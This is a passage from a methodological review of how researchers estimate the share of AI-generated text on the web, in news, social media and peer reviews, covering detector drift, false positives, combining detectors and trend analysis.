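Scoring all documents with one frozen version of the detector removes jumps caused by software updates, but differences between models remain and can distort the early years as well as the late ones. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 41 of 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. Such a detector would underestimate the amount of AI text in 2023 and overestimate the rise afterwards. This problem may have affected Shen and Wang's results for the earliest post-launch peer reviews, because they trained their detector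 on DeepSeek Reasoner alone.

An analyst can learn more from two frozen versions of a detector than from one by running both on the same stored documents. The amount of AI text is the same for both, so any difference in the flag rate must come from their error rates. This works only while both versions remain available. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished using it, and Epoch AI warns that vendors can update their detectors without notice. Researchers can keep a copy of an open detector such as Open Pangram indefinitely.

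Analysts can estimate the missing Se(m) by testing the detector at each release. They have the new model write texts of the kind in the archive, using prompts that real authors would use, and count the misses. The two results for GPT-5.4 show how much the choice of prompt can matter. Even a perfect test leaves the weights w(m, t) unknown. In the example above, a flag rate of 20% means a true share of 20% if nobody has adopted the new model and 58% if everybody has. Reliable figures on which models people use would narrow that range.

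Measuring vocabulary distance takes less work, since it requires only a sample of the new model's text. Nakajima and Mizuno propose it as an early sign that a detector needs checking, though they have not tried it on later releases.

Retraining on every new version restores sensitivity, but with a trade-off between false positives and misses. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them fired, they caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites by every version but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A journal that screens individual authors has good reason to prefer the single detector. The choice is less obvious for estimating a trend, because an analyst can measure false positives on old texts and subtract them, but doesn't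 know how many rewrites were missed. The combined false-positive rate grew from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with all 23, so the analyst would have to apply the full set to texts from every date.

### Two detectors with independent errors

In principle, a second detector can solve the identification problem. Let q₁ and q₂ be the flag rates of two detectors, F₁ and F₂ their false-positive rates from the control period, and q₁₂ the share of documents that both flag. If the detectors make their errors independently, both among human texts and among AI texts, then

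(1 − p)/p = (q₁₂ − q₁·q₂) / [(q₁ − F₁)·(q₂ − F₂)].

The equation no longer contains the detectors' sensitivities. The general approach goes back to Hui and Walter's 1980 work on diagnostic tests, which Visokay and colleagues cite. After the release, the first detector flags 20.05% of the abstracts in the archive. Suppose that a second detector, also with a 1% false-positive rate, flags 24.7%, and that both flag 15.5%. The right-hand side is then about 2.33, which gives the correct AI share of 30% without the analyst knowing that the detectors' sensitivities are 64.5% and 80%.

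The difficulty is that detectors' errors may not be independent. Visokay and colleagues checked this for Open Pangram and Binoculars, which work on different principles. Among 1.77 million English pages from the control period, both detectors flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI text, their results had correlations of 0.18 to 0.48, depending on the benchmark, because texts that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 4, which share a developer, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.56. Because of this overlap, Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their model to avoid counting much of the same evidence twice.

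Positive correlation makes the estimate too low. In the example, a correlation of 0.27 among the AI texts would reduce the estimated share from 30% to about 27%, and a correlation of 0.56 would reduce it to about 25%. Both estimates are closer to the truth than the 20% from one detector with an outdated sensitivity.

The method also needs two detectors that work. On web pages, Visokay and colleagues' second detector, Binoculars, had a J close to zero. This makes q₂ − F₂ close to zero too, so the formula breaks down and they could learn little from Binoculars about changes in the first detector's sensitivity. Kristanto and colleagues show more formally that combining detectors helps only if their errors don't coincide. Their combination of three detectors reached 94.2% accuracy on a test with unfamiliar models, but the newest of those models were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

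Ren and colleagues propose instead that the detector learn from the unlabelled documents it is judging. Given some texts that are certainly human and a mixed batch of unknown origin, their method looks for a classifier that accepts all the known human texts and as few of the unknown ones as possible. AI text from one model is fairly uniform, so even an unfamiliar model's output forms a cluster that the known human texts do not cover. In their tests on arXiv abstracts, a conventional detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The adaptive method came close to, or exceeded, the performance of a detector trained on the model that wrote the text. It needs no sample of the new model's text, but it does need human texts that resemble what people write now. Ren and colleagues found that conventional detectors increasingly mistake human writing for AI text as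 it becomes less like older samples.

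## What happens when human writing itself changes?

People take up new subjects and phrases, so a false-positive rate measured on old documents may not hold for new human writing. A detector trained on documents from 2021 may misclassify some human text from 2026 as AI text because its training data contained nothing similar. The false-positive rate F then rises after the control period, and the flag rate rises with it even if nobody uses a model. This increase is the term (1 − p)·ΔF in the decomposition of a change in the flag rate.

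Ren and colleagues complain that researchers have ignored this problem, and recent work supports their complaint. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022, and neither detector made a mistake. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.5%, and even this limit applies only to text from before 2022.

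### Recent text that is certainly human

Measuring F on recent human text would remedy this, but analysts can rarely be sure that a recent text is human. Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 news articles that Pangram 4.1 had labelled human and that were published after the newest models came out. Carbon flagged 0.5% of them, compared with 0.01% of texts the researchers trusted to be human. The extra flags may be false positives, or Pangram may have missed articles written by new models.

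A ban on AI does not guarantee human text. In the 2026 ICML experiment, Pangram classified only about half of the reviews as human in the group where AI was banned. Paying people to write under supervision is more reliable but expensive, and Ren and colleagues point out that paid writing differs from other human writing. The existing collections are also small. AITDNA, which Visokay and colleagues used, contains 95 English texts that recruited writers produced without AI. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 texts.

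Chatbots used as detectors can rely on signs that a text is old. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 inferred from a date in the text that it must predate language models. The accuracy of such a detector on the control period will overstate its accuracy on later text. To measure the effect of dates, Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. The strongest models' verdicts hardly changed, but the weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash switched to "AI" in 29 of its verdicts on who had supplied the ideas.

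### Pretending that chatbots arrived in 2010

Ren and colleagues lacked verified human text from the years after language models spread, so they simulated the problem with older text, treating 2010 as the last year in which text was certainly human. They trained a detector on 2,500 arXiv abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 AI-written ones from four current models, then tested it on abstracts from later years up to 2020, when nearly all text was still human.

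The sentence-level detector misclassified 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. The widely used mixture method, which estimates the AI share of a whole corpus from its word frequencies, attributed 2.3% of the 2010 human sentences to AI and 15.1% of the 2020 ones. Scores for AI sentences stayed fairly stable over the decade, so the increase in errors came from the human sentences.

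To study how human writing changes, the researchers compared abstracts from 2020 and 2025 in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, keeping only the 2025 sentences that their detectors rated as more than 90% likely to be human. GPT-5.5 generated 256 features of subject matter and 256 of style, and the researchers used a regression on each set to distinguish the two years. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, subject matter scored 0.752 and style only 0.549. Sentences from 2025 dealt with chain-of-thought reasoning and AI agents, while those from 2020 dealt with reinforcement learning and self-driving cars. A detector trained without human writing about AI agents may treat the subject itself as a sign of AI text. The style score may be too low, because the filter would have removed any human sentences that had come to resemble AI text.

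### Learning from the new text

The adaptive method that Ren and colleagues proposed for unfamiliar models starts from known human text. For changes in human writing they turned it round and started from known AI text, since anyone can have a model write about this year's subjects, whereas nobody can be sure of getting this year's human text. It works as follows:

1. Have current models rewrite abstracts from the year under study. This gives a set of known AI texts on that year's subjects.
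2. Add a sample of the year's actual abstracts, a mixture with an unknown AI share α.
3. Train a classifier to separate the known AI texts from the mixture. Texts in the mixture that resemble the AI set get high scores.
4. Estimate α from the top of the range. If only AI text scores above some cut-off, then α is the share of the mixture above it divided by the share of the known AI texts above it. With 24% of the mixture and 80% of the AI texts above the cut-off, α is 30%.
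5. Set aside that fraction of the mixture, starting from the highest scores, as presumed AI text. Treat the rest as human, retrain the classifier and return to step 4.

Step 4 is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a false-positive rate of zero. No step uses old human text, so outdated examples can't introduce error. In the simulation, the adaptive detector recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020. For a variant also trained on human text from 2010, the rate fell from 91.1% to 85.9%, so the old text brought back part of the error.

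Ren and colleagues then trained their detectors on data from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The conventional detectors found an increase in AI text more than three times as large as the adaptive detector did. The true share in those years is unknown, but the simulation suggests it is closer to the lower estimate.

The lower figure may be too low, however. The adaptive detector misses more AI text than a conventional one, and it relies on the known AI texts resembling those in the mixture. In the simulation, the same four models wrote both, and AI text made up half of the mixture. On arXiv, authors use other models and prompts and often edit the result, and the detector counts text unlike the known AI texts as human. Ren and colleagues did not test the method with models and human writing changing at once, as both have since 2022. Some of the abstracts they had models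 rewrite may also have been AI text already.

### From ten years to three

Analysts usually leave a gap of three to five years between their control period and the texts they judge, and scaling the simulation down to that gap requires an assumption about how drift accumulates. If drift adds a fixed number of points a year, the mixture method's error would grow by almost four points in three years. If drift multiplies the error by a fixed factor each year, the error would grow by less than two points. Either increase would be noticeable in a field where the method finds an AI share of 5% or 10%, but neither could explain the jump in its estimate for ICLR reviews from 1.6% to 10.6% in a single year. The flat estimates for conference reviews before ChatGPT are weaker evidence against drift than they appear, because the human reference text came from the same years.

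For a detector that starts with a false-positive rate of 1%, the range is wider. At the simulation's pace, the rate would reach nearly 5% in three years if it rose by a fixed number of points a year, but only 1.2% if it rose by a fixed factor. Pew Research Center's flag rates for .com pages stayed flat, which is evidence against the first possibility, since drift at that pace would have raised them from 1.1% in January 2021 to 3% by July 2022. Pew's samples are too small to reveal a rise to 1.2%.

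There are other reasons to expect less drift than in the simulation. Computer science grew from a minor part of arXiv to one of its largest fields during that decade, so some of the change came from the mix of subjects, which an analyst can correct for by treating each field separately. Ren and colleagues' detectors were also small models trained on a few thousand abstracts. Pangram, trained on millions of texts of many kinds, gave an estimate for 2023 and 2025 close to the adaptive one. The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since both methods can miss text from unfamiliar models.

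The simulation and Pew's flat readings cover only the period before ChatGPT, and the pace of drift may have changed since. Visokay and colleagues allow for a shift in F with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. That can accommodate the trained detector's drift of 0.8 over ten years in the simulation, but not the mixture method's drift of 2.0. Their model also applies one shift to all pages in a language group, because drift confined to one kind of page would look exactly like AI text spreading there.

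### People who pick up a model's words

Human writing may also change because people read so much chatbot prose. Unscripted speech is a good place to look for this, since nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into it. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 1,326 episodes of conversational podcasts on science and technology, with about 11 million words from before 2022 and as many from 2023 to 2025. The frequency of twenty words typical of chatbots rose by about 23% on average, while that of 87 synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. They leave open whether exposure to AI caused the increase.

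That average gives rare words nearly the same weight as common ones. Combined use of the twenty words rose only 4%, from 214 to 223 per million, because common ones such as "crucial" and "realm" declined. "Align", one of the five words that rose significantly, is also a technical term in AI research, so the podcasts' subjects may explain part of the result.

A much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), supports a causal reading. Its data now extend to April 2026 and cover 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a synthetic control, an average of words that ChatGPT does not favour, weighted to match the word's trend before ChatGPT's launch. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve"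 departed from its control.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after launch | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common after its launch. The same analysis showed no such acceleration with invented launch dates, set early enough that the following 18 months ended before the real launch.

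They also had 496 participants play an image-guessing game with a chatbot secretly set to favor one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new images aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. The favored synonym was chosen at random for each person, so the chatbot caused the difference. A single session can't show how long the habit lasts.

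These effects are small compared with the change in written text. If authors working without AI had increased their use of "delve" by 44%, as the podcast speakers did, the share of MDPI's articles containing it would have risen from 0.5% in 2022 to about 0.7% in 2024. Imitation would then explain only about 0.2 points of the actual 4.4-point rise. Scientists may read more chatbot prose than podcast speakers do, but they would have to imitate it many times more strongly to explain most of the rise.

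There is less direct evidence on unassisted writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which essays by people without access to a model varied in content, while those by heavy users formed a small separate cluster. Essays by people who had only asked a model for advice or information were closer to the unassisted ones. Desai and colleagues included stories people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram 4.1 classified 96% of these as human prose. A person's own prose apparently stays recognisable after brief contact with a model. Neither study covers people who have read chatbot text every day for years.

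Changes in human writing can also lead to underestimates of AI use. By the end of Yakura and colleagues' series, speakers in the general sample were using "delve" about a third less than its control predicted, perhaps because they knew it as a sign of ChatGPT. If writers avoid the word in the same way, the excess-word method will overestimate how often humans use it, and its lower bound for AI use will be too low.

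### Does imitation count as an effect of the release?

If someone picks up "delve" from ChatGPT and then uses it in text they write unaided, whether to count that text depends on what is being estimated. It is human text, so analysts estimating the prevalence of AI text should subtract detector flags on it as false positives. A study of how ChatGPT changed written English would have to include it, because the writer would not have picked up the habit without the release.

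Suppose that an archive contains no AI text before a launch and that the detector's false-positive rate is 1%. Three years later, 20% of new texts are AI-generated and the detector catches 90% of them. F has risen to 3%, one point through imitation and one through new subjects that have nothing to do with AI. The flag rate has gone from 1% to 20.4%. If nobody would have used a model without the launch, the rise of 19.4 points breaks down like this:

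| Source of the rise | Points | Is it AI text? | Did the launch cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated texts | 17.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Human texts that imitate models | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Human texts on unrelated new subjects | 0.9 | No | No |

To estimate how much text models write, an analyst would count only the 17.6 points, which correspond to the true share of 20%. The figure for how far the launch made writing look machine-made is 18.5 points. Correcting with the old false-positive rate gives an AI share of 21.8%, which measures neither quantity.

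Many of the human-written sentences from 2025 in Ren and colleagues' comparison are about language models, a topic that owes much of its popularity to ChatGPT. If a detector flags such a sentence because its training data included little human writing on the topic, ChatGPT's release contributed to the flag even though a person wrote the sentence.

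## Why do estimates for the web, news and social media disagree?

Published estimates of the AI share of the web range from 10% to about 50%, although they all describe 2025 or 2026 and mostly rely on detectors from one company. Pew, Graphite, and Visokay and colleagues all sampled Common Crawl. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead sampled the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they drew a set of web addresses, fetched the oldest saved copy of each page and ran Pangram on its longest paragraph.

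| Study and date | AI share | Pages | Detector | What counts as AI text | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2026 | 10% | English pages of any age | Open Pangram, all text on the page | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | None |
| Pew, July 2026 | 35% | Those dated after ChatGPT's launch | Same | Same | None |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | 24% | Pages of any age and language, with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars where there is English | AI-generated or AI-edited | False positives and misses |
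| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | 32.8% | The English-only ones | Both detectors | Same | Same |
| Dolezal and colleagues, first half of 2025 | 35% | English pages new to the Internet Archive | Pangram 3, longest paragraph | AI-generated or AI-assisted | None |
| Graphite, early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% | New English articles | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | More than half the text, or GPTZero's "AI" or "mixed" | None described |

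### New pages and all pages

Pew's two figures come from the same crawl, but the 10% is the share of all pages that Open Pangram flags, while the 35% is the share among pages newer than ChatGPT. If Open Pangram wrongly flags about 1% of older pages, the two figures are consistent if about 26% of the pages are newer than ChatGPT, since 0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% is about 10%.

That calculation assumes undated pages resemble dated ones. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web. Articles and blog posts usually have a date, while shop listings and contact pages often don't. The July sample contains at most 1,500 dated pages, so the 35% estimate also has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points.

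Most of the 15-point gap between Graphite's 50% and Pew's 35% comes from the different periods they cover. Graphite measures each quarter separately, and its 50% is for the latest quarters. Pew pools all pages published since the launch in November 2022, including the first months, when AI text was still rare. Graphite's share was close to zero at the launch, 35.9% a year later and 48% after two years, and has stayed near 50% since. If publishers put out the same number of articles every month, Graphite's shares would average about 38% for the whole period up to March 2026, which is close to Pew's figure.

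Pew cites the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues as consistent with its own result. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Dolezal figure describes pages that were new in the first half of 2025. Graphite's figure for the same months is about 50%, so the gap between Graphite and Dolezal does need explaining.

Estimates differ partly because studies sample different types of page. Graphite kept only pages with article markup, which is code that publishers add mainly for search engines, and only if its classifier judged them to be articles or list-style articles. Dolezal and colleagues sampled web pages in general. They also treated a page as new when the Internet Archive first saved it, which can happen years after someone wrote it. If three in ten of their "new" pages were older than ChatGPT, a true AI share of 50% among the rest would come out as 35%.

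How a study weights sites also matters, though less. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a small local business counts as much as a national newspaper. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. They estimate that 11.6% of pages in the top tier are AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The bottom tier has 90% of the sites but only about two fifths of the pages, so counting sites instead of pages would raise their overall estimate of 24% by at most four points. Weighting pages by how much people read them would probably lower it, since by one measure the top tier gets 30% of the attention with 4% of the pages.

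### Two results from one archive

The age of pages can't explain why Pew and Visokay disagree. Both groups sampled existing pages of all ages from Common Crawl, a month apart, and used the same open Pangram model, yet they report AI shares of 10% and 32.8% for English pages.

Correcting for detector errors explains little of the 23-point gap. Pew's procedure flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Open Pangram's sensitivity on benchmark texts was about 72%. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen formula raises Pew's estimate from 10% to (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or 12.7%, which closes about three points of the gap. Even that may be too large a correction, because the statistical model of Visokay and colleagues, which is also fitted to the flags on real pages, gives a much higher sensitivity for English. Its J reaches 0.97 for some groups of pages, and J can't exceed the sensitivity,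 so the sensitivity in the control period must be at least 97%. The model lowers this to roughly 93% for later pages, which would make Pew's corrected figure 9.8%.

The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and navigation pages, which removed 42% of the captured pages. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length. If none of the dropped pages are AI text, 32.8% of the remaining pages equals about 19% of all captured English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all captured English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range.

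Different definitions of an English page may explain some of the remaining gap. Visokay and colleagues put bilingual pages in a separate group, with an AI share of 20.2%. If Pew counted such pages as English, the comparable Visokay figure is 27.6% of pages with enough text, or about 16% of all captures.

The remaining gap, between 16% to 19% and 10% to 13%, probably comes from differences in the text each group gave the detector and the cut-off it used. Pew gave Open Pangram all the text on a page, including menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text. Open Pangram scores the extent to which a text is AI-written, so a human-written menu around an AI-written article can pull the page's score below the cut-off.

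The cut-offs differ because Pew chose 0.2 to match the open model's results to those of the commercial Pangram 3.3, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs on human texts from a benchmark. Their false-positive rate on English-only pages from before 2022 was over four times Pew's rate on similar material. A procedure that flags more human pages usually also catches more lightly edited AI pages, and subtracting the false positives does not remove those extra AI pages from the estimate. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much each difference contributes.

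Pew compared Open Pangram with Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors can agree that often without flagging the same pages. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that they agreed on only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. Pew's total may therefore be about right by the standard of Pangram 3.3, the commercial detector, even if many individual labels are wrong by that standard.

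### How much AI help counts

Including AI-assisted text could raise an estimate a great deal, but it makes little difference for Graphite's articles. Graphite reports that GPTZero labelled 6.4% of them "mixed" and Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%. Leaving out GPTZero's mixed articles would lower the average of the three detectors by about two points.

Estimates disagree partly because detectors differ in how they classify text that people and models wrote together. On essays and scientific texts of this kind, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%, although the two caught nearly the same share of fully AI-written benchmark texts. Open Pangram also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words. A study that uses Binoculars will therefore report much less AI text than one that uses Open Pangram wherever people mostly use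 chatbots as co-writers.

The estimate for newspapers depends on what counts as AI content. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% "AI-generated" and another 3.9% "mixed", so the headline figure of 9.1% is almost twice the share it attributes mainly to a model. False positives are negligible here, since Pangram's false positive rate in tests was 0.1% or less.

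Even the 9.1% is far below the 35% to 50% that other studies found for new web pages in the same year, although the studies share some detectors. The most likely explanation is that newspapers publish less AI text than the average website. Within the sample, newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 had a flag rate of 1.7%, compared with 9.3% for smaller ones. In the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles but 4.5% of opinion pieces, many of them by guest contributors.

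Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, compared with 8% of the English ones. To check whether machine translation had inflated this figure, Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation lowered Pangram's scores more often than it raised them, so it is probably not the cause of the high flag rate, although the test used only one translation model.

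Some direct evidence also supports Pangram's labels. Advance Publications, which owns several local papers, discloses that it uses AI for weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather articles.

### Social media

In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the blogging site Medium with the question-and-answer site Quora and the discussion site Reddit. They trained a detector on text from 12 models, including posts that a model had only polished, and measured its false positives on posts from 2018 to 2021.

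| Platform | Texts | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, end of series | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1,170,821 articles | 1.8% | 37.0% (October 2024) | 1.8% |
| Quora | 245,131 answers | 2.1% | 39.0% (October 2024) | 1.4% |
| Reddit | 982,440 comments | 1.3% | 2.5% (July 2024) | 1.7% |

False positives can't explain the increases on Medium and Quora. On Reddit, most flags are false positives, and subtracting them leaves an AI share of about 0.8% if the detector misses little AI text. The Medium figure probably includes many human-written articles polished by a model, because the detector's training data labeled these as AI text. On Medium, too, small publishers used AI most. Authors with up to 1,000 followers had an average flag rate of 54%, while the rate for authors with large followings was mostly below 25%.

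A newer study of Reddit, *Machines in the Crowd?*, also finds little AI text. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024 with Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable the words are. To avoid false positives, they counted a text as AI only at a score of 0.99 or more and left out texts shorter than 250 tokens, which removed about three quarters of the comments. They describe AI text as marginal overall, with monthly peaks of up to 9% in some communities. The highest share for comments was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers in February 2023.

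In each of their five categories of community, the highest monthly share among comments fell between February and September 2023. Reddit users may have experimented with ChatGPT and then lost interest, but the detector may also have missed text from newer models. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, which also used Fast-DetectGPT, found almost the same scores for 2024–25 as for 2021–22. Yet when its researchers tested the detector on Reddit-style text from four models, it missed most of the modern models' comments. A flat series from such a detector is therefore weak evidence about how much AI text there is.

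The same study shows how a minimum length can change the sample. The share of posts long enough for the detector, which needs 200 characters, rose from 54% to 75% in informational communities and from 21% to 42% in the control communities. The later sample therefore includes kinds of posts that the earlier one left out.

The web studies can't fill this gap. Common Crawl misses much of social media because many platforms block it or require a login. When it does capture a thread of short comments, Visokay and colleagues' detectors score the thread as one document.

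### Complaints, press releases and job advertisements

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to other kinds of everyday writing from January 2022 to September 2024, including 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator and 537,413 company press releases.

| Texts | Early level | Later in 2023 | Last reading |
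|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% (before ChatGPT) | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% (before ChatGPT) | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| United Nations press releases | 3.1% (early 2023) | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter 2024) |
| LinkedIn job advertisements by small firms | 0–2% (before ChatGPT) | 6–10% (July) | 5–10% (October 2023) |

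As with the peer reviews, these are shares of text, not of documents.

The estimated AI share of job advertisements depends on which firms are sampled. Across all firms it was only 3% to 4%, so Liang and colleagues concentrated on small firms, arguing that large ones reuse old advertisements and have staff to write new ones. The share reached 10% to 15% in some occupations for firms founded after 2015, but mostly stayed below 5% for those founded before 1980.

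Liang and colleagues conclude that growth was rapid until the middle or end of 2023 and then levelled off, but the evidence for the levelling off is uneven. The estimate for Newswire press releases did stop growing. The job data end in October 2023, three months after their peak, which is too soon to establish a plateau. The estimate for United Nations press releases rose another 3.6 points in the final year, so its growth slowed but did not stop. Liang and colleagues suggest that the people willing to use chatbots may already have been using them, or that newer models' text may have become harder to tell from human writing.

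### Levelling off or speeding up?

Graphite found a later plateau, with its three detectors flagging 49.6% of articles in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the fourth and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suspects that publishers held back after finding that AI articles do badly in search results. Over roughly the same period, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages grew by 8.1 points a year, up from 4.6 before January 2025. For English-only pages, growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. Pew's uncorrected flag rates for .com pages sped up similarly, from 1.9 points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 3.9 in 2025, but this is weak confirmation because Pew used the same detector.

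Part of the conflict disappears once we separate stock from flow. Suppose that new pages replace a fraction r of the stock each year. If f is the AI share of the new pages and s the AI share of all pages, then s changes each year by

Δs = r·(f − s), with s taken at the start of the year.

When f has jumped to 50% and stays there, s keeps rising for years, because pages that are half AI text keep replacing pages that contain almost none. Falling detector sensitivity can complicate this further. In the invented example below, with r = 20% and no false positives, the flags are identical whether AI use levels off and the detector catches everything or AI use keeps growing while the detector gets worse.

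| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pages flagged, in both histories | 20% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| All pages flagged, in both histories | 4.0% | 11.6% | 19.3% | 25.4% |
| If use levels off: true share of new pages | 20% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| If use keeps growing: sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| If use keeps growing: true share of new pages | 20% | 42% | 55.6% | 62.5% |
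| If use keeps growing: true share of all pages | 4.0% | 11.6% | 20.4% | 28.8% |

The share of new pages that the detector flags is flat from 2025, as in Graphite's data. But the share of all pages that it flags grows by an average of 6.9 points a year in the last two years, up from 5.8 in the first two. If AI use is still growing and the detector's sensitivity is falling, the true growth rises from 5.8 to 8.6 points a year.

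Combining Graphite's curve for new articles with Visokay's estimates for English-only pages gives a rough idea of how much the lag between new pages and the total stock explains. The growth in the stock's AI share before January 2025 fits if new pages replace about 26% of the stock each year. At that rate, and with Graphite's 50% AI share for new pages, the stock's AI share should have grown by about 7.3 points a year since then, compared with the estimated 10.8. The lag therefore explains only a small part of the speed-up. To explain all of it, the AI share of new English pages would have to have averaged about 66% since January 2025, or new pages would have to replace 44% of the stock each year.

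The true share of new pages may well be above 50% if Graphite's detectors have been missing more AI text. Their miss rates were below 5% in Graphite's tests, but all the test articles came from one simple procedure, and people who publish AI articles may edit them or prompt more carefully. AI text may also have stopped spreading among articles while still spreading on company sites and other pages that Graphite leaves out. The two least central tiers of sites, which include many small businesses, account for 79% of the increase that Visokay and colleagues estimate since December 2021.

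Graphite's articles all come from a crawl in March 2026, so articles that had disappeared by then are missing. If sites full of AI articles shut down sooner than others, Graphite's curve is too low for 2023 and 2024, and the AI share of new articles may have been falling during the apparent plateau.

The speed-up is no more certain. The detector may have become better at recognising the models in use, or it may be making more false alarms. Visokay and colleagues tested the second possibility in a pilot on a smaller sample, letting the false-positive rate drift gradually instead of changing once after 2021. This version fitted the data about as well as the original, but in it the late rise in flags came from false alarms. The estimated AI share therefore declined towards the end of the series and finished between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, so they describe the final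 level as conditional on assuming a single change. They also ran 16 other variants on the full data. The 14 that allowed both a single shift in the error rates and a changing AI share all gave between 22.3% and 24.2%, but that agreement depends on the same assumption.

The two trends imply conflicting forecasts. If Graphite's trend continues, half of new articles will be AI text indefinitely, and the share among all such articles will slowly level off at 50%. If the AI share of English-only pages keeps growing by 10.8 points a year, it will pass 50% in early 2028 and reach 100% in late 2032, so linear growth can't continue for long. An analyst who credits every change in trend to new releases would conclude from Graphite's data that models released since early 2025 have added nothing to the AI share of new articles, and from Visokay's data that they have nearly doubled the growth of AI text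 on the web.

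## Does a break at the launch date show that the launch caused the rise?

Graphite's plateau and the speed-up that Visokay and colleagues estimate are both changes in a trend, and a model release nearly always falls close to such a change. The standard test for a change at a known date is the interrupted time series, a regression that epidemiologists use to evaluate health interventions. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for interventions that start at a clearly defined time. They also recommend deciding in advance what shape the effect should have, which many studies fail to do.

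### The regression

In the form that Lopez Bernal and colleagues published in 2020 as a correction to their tutorial, the regression is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁·T + β₂·Xₜ + β₃·(T − T₀)·Xₜ,

plus a random error for each month. Here Yₜ is the outcome in month T, such as a flag rate, T₀ is the month of the launch, and Xₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on.

- β₀ is the level at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the monthly change before the launch.
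- β₂ is the jump at the launch, measured from the old trend.
- β₃ is the change of slope, meaning how much faster the series grows each month than it did before.

The estimated effect k months after the launch is β₂ + β₃·k, the gap between the new line and an extension of the old one. The correction matters because β₂ is the jump at the launch only if the last term counts months from T₀. If it counted them from the start of the series, β₂ would be the gap between the two lines in month zero. With a launch in month 35 and a slope change of one point a month, β₂ would then differ from the jump at the launch by 35 points.

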